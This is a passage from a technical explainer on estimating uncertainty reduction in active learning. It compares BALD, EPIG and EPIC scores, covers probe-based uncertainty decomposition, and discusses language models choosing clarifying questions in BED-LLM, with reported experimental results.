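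More data cannot correct some errors in the likelihood. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) replicated psychological experiments on how people judge individuals. In one study, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the model assigns the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives that hypothesis zero probability, whatever the prior was.

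Less extreme errors can also mislead, especially when pieces of evidence depend on each other. Five news articles that each favour a claim by 4 to 1 raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.999 if they are independent. If they all repeat one report, the probability should rise only to 0.8. Uncertainty falls by 0.685 nats in the first case and 0.193 in the second. Running the first calculation in Python would not reveal that the articles share a source.

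Qiu and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they replaced their simulated users with 500 people. The Bayesian assistant assumes that every choice fits the user's preferences perfectly, so one careless choice is enough to make it rule out the user's true preferences, and later rounds cannot correct the mistake. People's choices often contradicted the preferences they had stated. All the systems became much less accurate, and the language models trained to imitate the assistant did better than the assistant itself.

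## Estimating the reduction in advance to choose the next label or question

Labels are often much harder to get than the cases they belong to. A hospital may have 10,000 scans but only enough radiologists' time to diagnose 100 of them. In active learning, a model helps choose which cases to label. A natural rule is to pick the case whose label should reduce uncertainty the most, but this requires estimating the reduction before the label exists.

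### Simulating the next label

The estimate takes four steps for each candidate case:

1. Draw a possible label from the current predictive distribution.
2. Update the model as if the label were real, or approximate the update.
3. Compute the new uncertainty about whatever one wants to predict.
4. Average over the possible labels and subtract the result from the present uncertainty.

In symbols,

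$$\mathrm{EUR}^{\text{est}}(\pi,m) = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{p_n(y^+)}\big[h[q_{n+m}]\big],$$

where $y^+$ stands for the $m$ simulated observations and $q_{n+m}$ for the result of the simulated update. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that several well-known rules for choosing data are special cases of this formula.

The estimate can be wrong because the simulated labels are unrealistic or because the simulated update differs from the real one. For the coin with seven heads in ten flips, the update is exact, so only the simulated flips can cause an error, as happened when the real coin was fair and the next flip raised the variance on average. Unrealistic simulated labels can affect any updating method, and the resulting error tends to be worst when data are scarce.

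Simulating the wrong update is mainly a problem for methods that retrain. With 10,000 scans, two possible diagnoses and five networks, a full simulation would take 100,000 training runs to choose one label. In practice, people keep the networks fixed and reweight them as a Bayesian would, then retrain them once the real label arrives. Forests have the same problem. In the clinic's forest, reweighting the trees could only predict a fall in variance, but regrowing the forest raised it on average. In-context learners largely avoid this error because their real update is a forward pass with a longer context, which a simulation can run directly.

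Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, show that the usual estimate of irreducible uncertainty can be far from what remains after more data. They trained networks on 10 images of handwritten digits and then on 10,000. With deep ensembles, dropout and variational inference, much of the uncertainty estimated to be irreducible after 10 images had disappeared after 10,000. With the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network, this estimate rose for many test images.

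Their remedy is to make the real update smaller. They train a large network on unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of features, then freeze the network and let new labels update only a small predictor on top. An approximate Bayesian update takes less compute and is more accurate for the small predictor than for the whole network. The frozen network also captures which images resemble each other, so the model doesn't need labels to learn this. These models predicted much better than models trained on labelled images alone.

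### Why the BALD score works for choosing data

The BALD score can serve as a forecast of the long-run fall in predictive entropy or of the information that one more outcome will give about the parameters. In the experiments that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports, labelling the cases with the highest BALD score led to better predictions than labelling those with the highest predictive entropy. This would be surprising if choosing labels well depended on long-run forecasts, because predictive entropy was the better long-run forecast in the two small-data studies mentioned earlier.

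The paper's proposed answer is that short-run gain matters because active learning looks only one or a few steps ahead. This fits the paper's coin tests, where the BALD score predicted one-step gain better than it predicted the long-run fall in uncertainty.

Another part of the answer may be that the choice depends only on the order of the scores. If BALD underestimates every case's reduction by 1.4 nats, it still picks the right case. Predictive entropy can forecast the reduction better for most cases and still pick the wrong ones. For example, if a few scans are too blurred for anyone to diagnose, they will have the highest entropy and use up the labelling budget.

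In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such noise by training programs to choose observations in three artificial tasks. Some programs earned a reward for surprise, the negative log probability of what they observed, which averages to the predictive entropy. With accurate feedback, these programs did well in Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs, and in a game about discovering chemical rules. When some of the feedback was random, they did worse than choosing at random. They also did worse than choosing at random in the third task, which was to learn an unknown function from measurements that were noisier in some places than in others. Programs rewarded for improving later predictions did well in all these cases.

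### Information about parameters and about predictions

BALD's short-run gain concerns the parameters, and much of it may be irrelevant to the predictions one needs. A flip of the coin gives 0.0397 nats about the bias but lowers the entropy of the following flip by only 0.0029. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, therefore score a candidate $x$ by how much its label $y$ should lower the entropy at a randomly drawn target case $x_*$:

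$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H[p_n(y_*\mid x_*)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p_n(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\Big].$$

They call this the expected predictive information gain. It is the simulate-and-update estimate for one label under log loss when the simulated update is exactly Bayesian. It cannot exceed the BALD score.

Suppose a hospital wants to diagnose adults, but its pool also contains scans of infants. One unknown rule determines the infants' labels exactly, and another determines the adults' labels with 90% reliability. Each rule is equally likely to go either way. A third kind of scan is so blurred that its label amounts to a coin flip. The scores, in nats, are:

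| Candidate | Predictive entropy | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Adult | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.222 |
| Blurred scan | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy can't tell the three apart. BALD avoids the blurred scan but chooses the infant, and only EPIG chooses the adult.

The gap between BALD and EPIG has no upper limit. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider learning a curve from noisy measurements when only its values between 0 and 1 matter. Under their settings, ten measurements at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 would give about 3.5 nats of information about the curve but practically none about the part that matters. With more measurements at even greater distances, the information about the curve would grow without limit, while the information about the part that matters would approach zero.

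Large pools make this worse because they contain more odd cases. In a simulated two-class problem with a budget of 50 labels, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 candidates, it did far worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. EPIG also had a clear lead in telling handwritten 1s from 7s, even though the pool contained all ten digits.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested random forests, treating each tree as one possible parameter value. On three standard datasets with up to 300 labels, EPIG matched or beat BALD for both forests and neural networks. They used scikit-learn's default forests, which grow trees fully, so each tree votes for one class with certainty and the BALD score equals the predictive entropy. EPIG can still differ between candidates with the same BALD score because it compares the trees' votes on a candidate with their votes on a target. Suppose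 half the trees vote "positive" on the candidate and half vote "positive" on the target. EPIG is 0.693 nats if the same trees vote "positive" both times, and zero if the two sets of votes are unrelated. The BALD score is 0.693 nats in both cases.

The real update grows new trees, so these scores don't predict the next forest's uncertainty. The experiments measured the accuracy of the final models, which shows that the scores led to useful labels but not whether uncertainty fell by the estimated amount.

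### When the update is one forward pass

Tabular models such as TabPFN make it possible to simulate the real update. Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, adds each candidate to the context with each of its possible labels in turn and reads off the new predictions for the target cases. The resulting score, EPIC, is

$$\mathrm{EPIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H[\bar p(y_*\mid x_*)] - \sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\,H[p(y_*\mid x_*, D\cup\{(x,y)\})]\Big],$$

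where $D$ is the current context and $\bar p$ is the average of the updated predictions, weighted by the probability of each label.

For an exact Bayesian, $\bar p$ equals the current prediction, so EPIC equals EPIG. TabPFN lacks the martingale property, so the two can differ. Suppose the model gives a target case a probability of 0.7, and the candidate's two equally likely labels would change it to 0.75 or 0.45. The average is 0.6, so EPIC is $0.673 - 0.625 = 0.048$ nats. But the current entropy is 0.611, so the model's uncertainty would rise by 0.014 nats on average. EPIC can't show this rise because it is never negative. It measures how strongly the label would affect the target predictions, which may be more useful for choosing data than the expected reduction in uncertainty.

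Frey tested EPIC on 20 classification datasets with TabICL, a model similar to TabPFN. Each run started with one labelled row per class and added ten rows at a time until it reached 100 labels, or half the available rows in the smallest datasets. Each round scored at most 64 candidates to save time. The table gives Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance-level agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement.

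| Rule | Rows it labels | Final $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ averaged over the run, relative to EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any | 0.536 | −0.026 |
| Coreset | spread across the features | 0.520 | −0.055 |
| Hybrid | uncertain and spread out | 0.549 | +0.003 |
| Margin | top two classes almost tied | 0.563 | −0.012 |
| Target-Coverage | near test cases far from any labelled row | 0.564 | −0.008 |
| TANN | near the most uncertain test cases | 0.570 | 0.000 |
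| EPIC | highest EPIC score | 0.578 | 0 |

EPIC had the best final score and beat Hybrid on 15 of the 20 datasets, although the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons ($p=0.064$). Hybrid was ahead for roughly the first 60 labels. On the eight datasets with the most rows, Hybrid reached 60% of the $\kappa$ from labelling every row when 1% of the rows had labels, compared with 51% for EPIC. With 10% labelled, EPIC reached 87% and Hybrid 82%. Frey attributes EPIC's early weakness to the model's predictions, which carry little information at first. The simulated update is nearly exact here, so the weakness probably comes from unrealistic simulated labels.

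EPIC's first place is weaker evidence for the quality of the uncertainty estimates than it appears. EPIC is given the features of the test cases, and Target-Coverage, which uses those features but no uncertainty estimates, achieved two thirds of EPIC's improvement over random labelling. TANN, which uses the model's uncertainty about the test cases but never simulates an update, was statistically indistinguishable from EPIC and took 18 seconds per run on the larger datasets, compared with 145 for EPIC. When Frey repeated the study with TabPFN, EPIC again finished first, but labelling the neighbours of randomly chosen test cases was no better than random labelling.

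The size of the estimates matters more for deciding when to stop than for choosing the next label. The largest EPIC score in a round fell from about 0.1 nats to 0.002 as labels accumulated, as expected. But stopping each run when the score dropped below a threshold improved $\kappa$ by at most 0.010 over stopping every run at the same fraction of its budget. Whether or not TabICL's estimates had the right size, the labels chosen with them were also useful for training other models. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, reached a $\kappa$ of 0.530 with EPIC's labels and 0.498 with labels it had chosen by its own margins.

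Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when each observation can depend on the one before, as with positions in a maze, no formula based on finitely many of an in-context learner's predictions can estimate the information gain without bias in every such environment. If observations are independent once the hidden parameters are known, the bias disappears as the number of later observations grows. The estimate then compares how well the model predicts all later observations with and without a given one in its context. For the coin, this improvement averages 0.0029 nats with one later flip and approaches 0.0397 with many. The comparison needs real later observations, so it can be used to train a program to choose well but can't score a new candidate directly. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that a model pretrained on randomly chosen data may predict less accurately on data selected by an active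 rule.

### Bounding the irreducible part with a probe

Imagined data can also help to split a language model's uncertainty without sampling any parameters. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* adds an invented input $Z$, the probe, to the prompt and lets the model supply possible answers $U$. It then measures the average entropy of the original prediction with each answer in the prompt:

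$$V_a = \mathbb{E}_{U}\big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*, U, Z, D)]\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the irreducible part under a Bayesian model. The inequality holds because an answer to the probe can't be more informative than the parameters. The fall in entropy is therefore a lower bound on the reducible part, and the method searches for the probe that produces the largest fall.

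The experiments used one probe at a time, which can leave the bound very loose. For the coin, one imagined flip lowers the entropy by 0.0029 nats, or 7% of the reducible 0.0397 nats. The bound also assumes that the model is Bayesian. To meet this assumption more closely, the method checks the martingale property and discards probes whose imagined answers change the average prediction by more than a set amount. The paper acknowledges that a model can pass this check without being Bayesian.

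One test used a game with five buttons. The best button pays out with probability $p+0.1$ and the others with probability $p-0.1$. At each turn, the program adds $\alpha$ times an uncertainty, either the total variance or the reducible variance, to each button's estimated payoff and presses the button with the highest sum. The table gives the regret, which is the average payoff lost per turn compared with always pressing the best button, for all runs and for the worst 30%.

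| Setting | Total variance: all, worst | Reducible variance: all, worst |
|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$, $\alpha=2$ | 0.100, 0.196 | 0.087, 0.147 |
| $p=0.5$, $\alpha=5$ | 0.100, 0.198 | 0.124, 0.152 |
| $p=0.6$, $\alpha=2$ | 0.035, 0.198 | 0.068, 0.149 |
| $p=0.6$, $\alpha=5$ | 0.158, 0.199 | 0.105, 0.140 |
| $p=0.7$, $\alpha=2$ | 0.076, 0.199 | 0.050, 0.092 |
| $p=0.7$, $\alpha=5$ | 0.151, 0.195 | 0.092, 0.135 |

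Reducible variance always gave better results in the worst runs, where programs using total variance hardly ever pressed the best button. Results over all runs were mixed and varied a lot by chance. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule itself. With $p=0.7$ and $\alpha=5$, even with every payoff known, a program using total variance would score the best button $0.8 + 5\times0.16 = 1.6$ and the others $0.6 + 5\times0.24 = 1.8$, so it would always press a worse button. Any bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates avoids this problem. A classical rule that only counts presses and payoffs had a regret of 0.094 over all runs and 0.122 to 0.128 in the worst ones, where it beat reducible variance in five of the six settings. The game therefore shows that the estimated reducible part shrinks with evidence, but it is a weak test of whether the estimate is the right size.

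The paper also used the reducible part of the uncertainty to recognise questions from an unfamiliar dataset. This worked better than using total uncertainty for four of six pairs of datasets, but worse than guessing for three of the six.

### Choosing questions for a language model

Language models can also gather data by asking their users questions. If someone asks for a job advert without naming the audience or the length, a clarifying question may remove most of the uncertainty about what to write. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring such questions by expected information gain. It also proposes calling uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it. The paper criticises an earlier method that classed ambiguity in a request as aleatoric yet recommended asking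 the user to resolve it.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a working system of this kind and tested it mainly on 20 Questions. At each turn, the language model lists possible targets, and the system removes those that conflict with earlier answers and treats the remaining ones, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions and gives the probability of each answer $y$ for every target. The system asks the question $x$ with the highest value of

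$$H\Big[\tfrac1N\sum_n p(y\mid\theta_n,x)\Big] - \tfrac1N\sum_n H\big[p(y\mid\theta_n,x)\big].$$

This is the BALD formula with possible targets in place of parameters. In the paper's example, asking whether a mystery celebrity is European scores $0.97 - 0.17 = 0.80$ bits, because the answer is clear for most candidates and divides them evenly. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only $0.89 - 0.88 = 0.01$ bits, because the answer is almost as uncertain but would remain so even if we knew who the person was.

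The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target, with 100 targets in each category.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Predictive entropy instead of information gain | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Model picks from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Simulated answers, with the model updating its beliefs | 70% | 55% | 26% |
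| No removal of conflicting targets | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across six language models, BED-LLM's success rate was on average 37 percentage points higher than when the model simply asked questions. It was still higher when a different language model gave the answers.

The fifth method in the table applies the simulate-and-update estimate directly. It simulates each possible answer and measures how much the model's uncertainty about the target falls. This would give the same scores as BED-LLM's formula under exact Bayesian inference, because mutual information is symmetric. But with a language model, it requires reliable probabilities over every possible animal or celebrity after each simulated answer, while BED-LLM needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for one target at a time.

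Choosing by information gain did not help when the beliefs were bad. When conflicting targets were not removed, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things with this method than when it simply asked questions. BED-LLM's success also doesn't show that its beliefs are calibrated. It gives all remaining targets equal weight, so going from 16 targets to 8 lowers the entropy by 0.693 nats whether or not the right one is on the list. It can still do well because the game rewards questions that divide the plausible targets well, and equal weights are good enough for choosing them.

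The gains were smaller when the system had five questions to learn a user's taste in films. Choosing questions by predictive entropy was no better on this task than letting the model ask its own, because it also favours questions with unpredictable but irrelevant answers, such as the user's favourite ice cream. All six language models date from 2024, and in Filbry and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, keeping beliefs outside the model no longer helped consistently.
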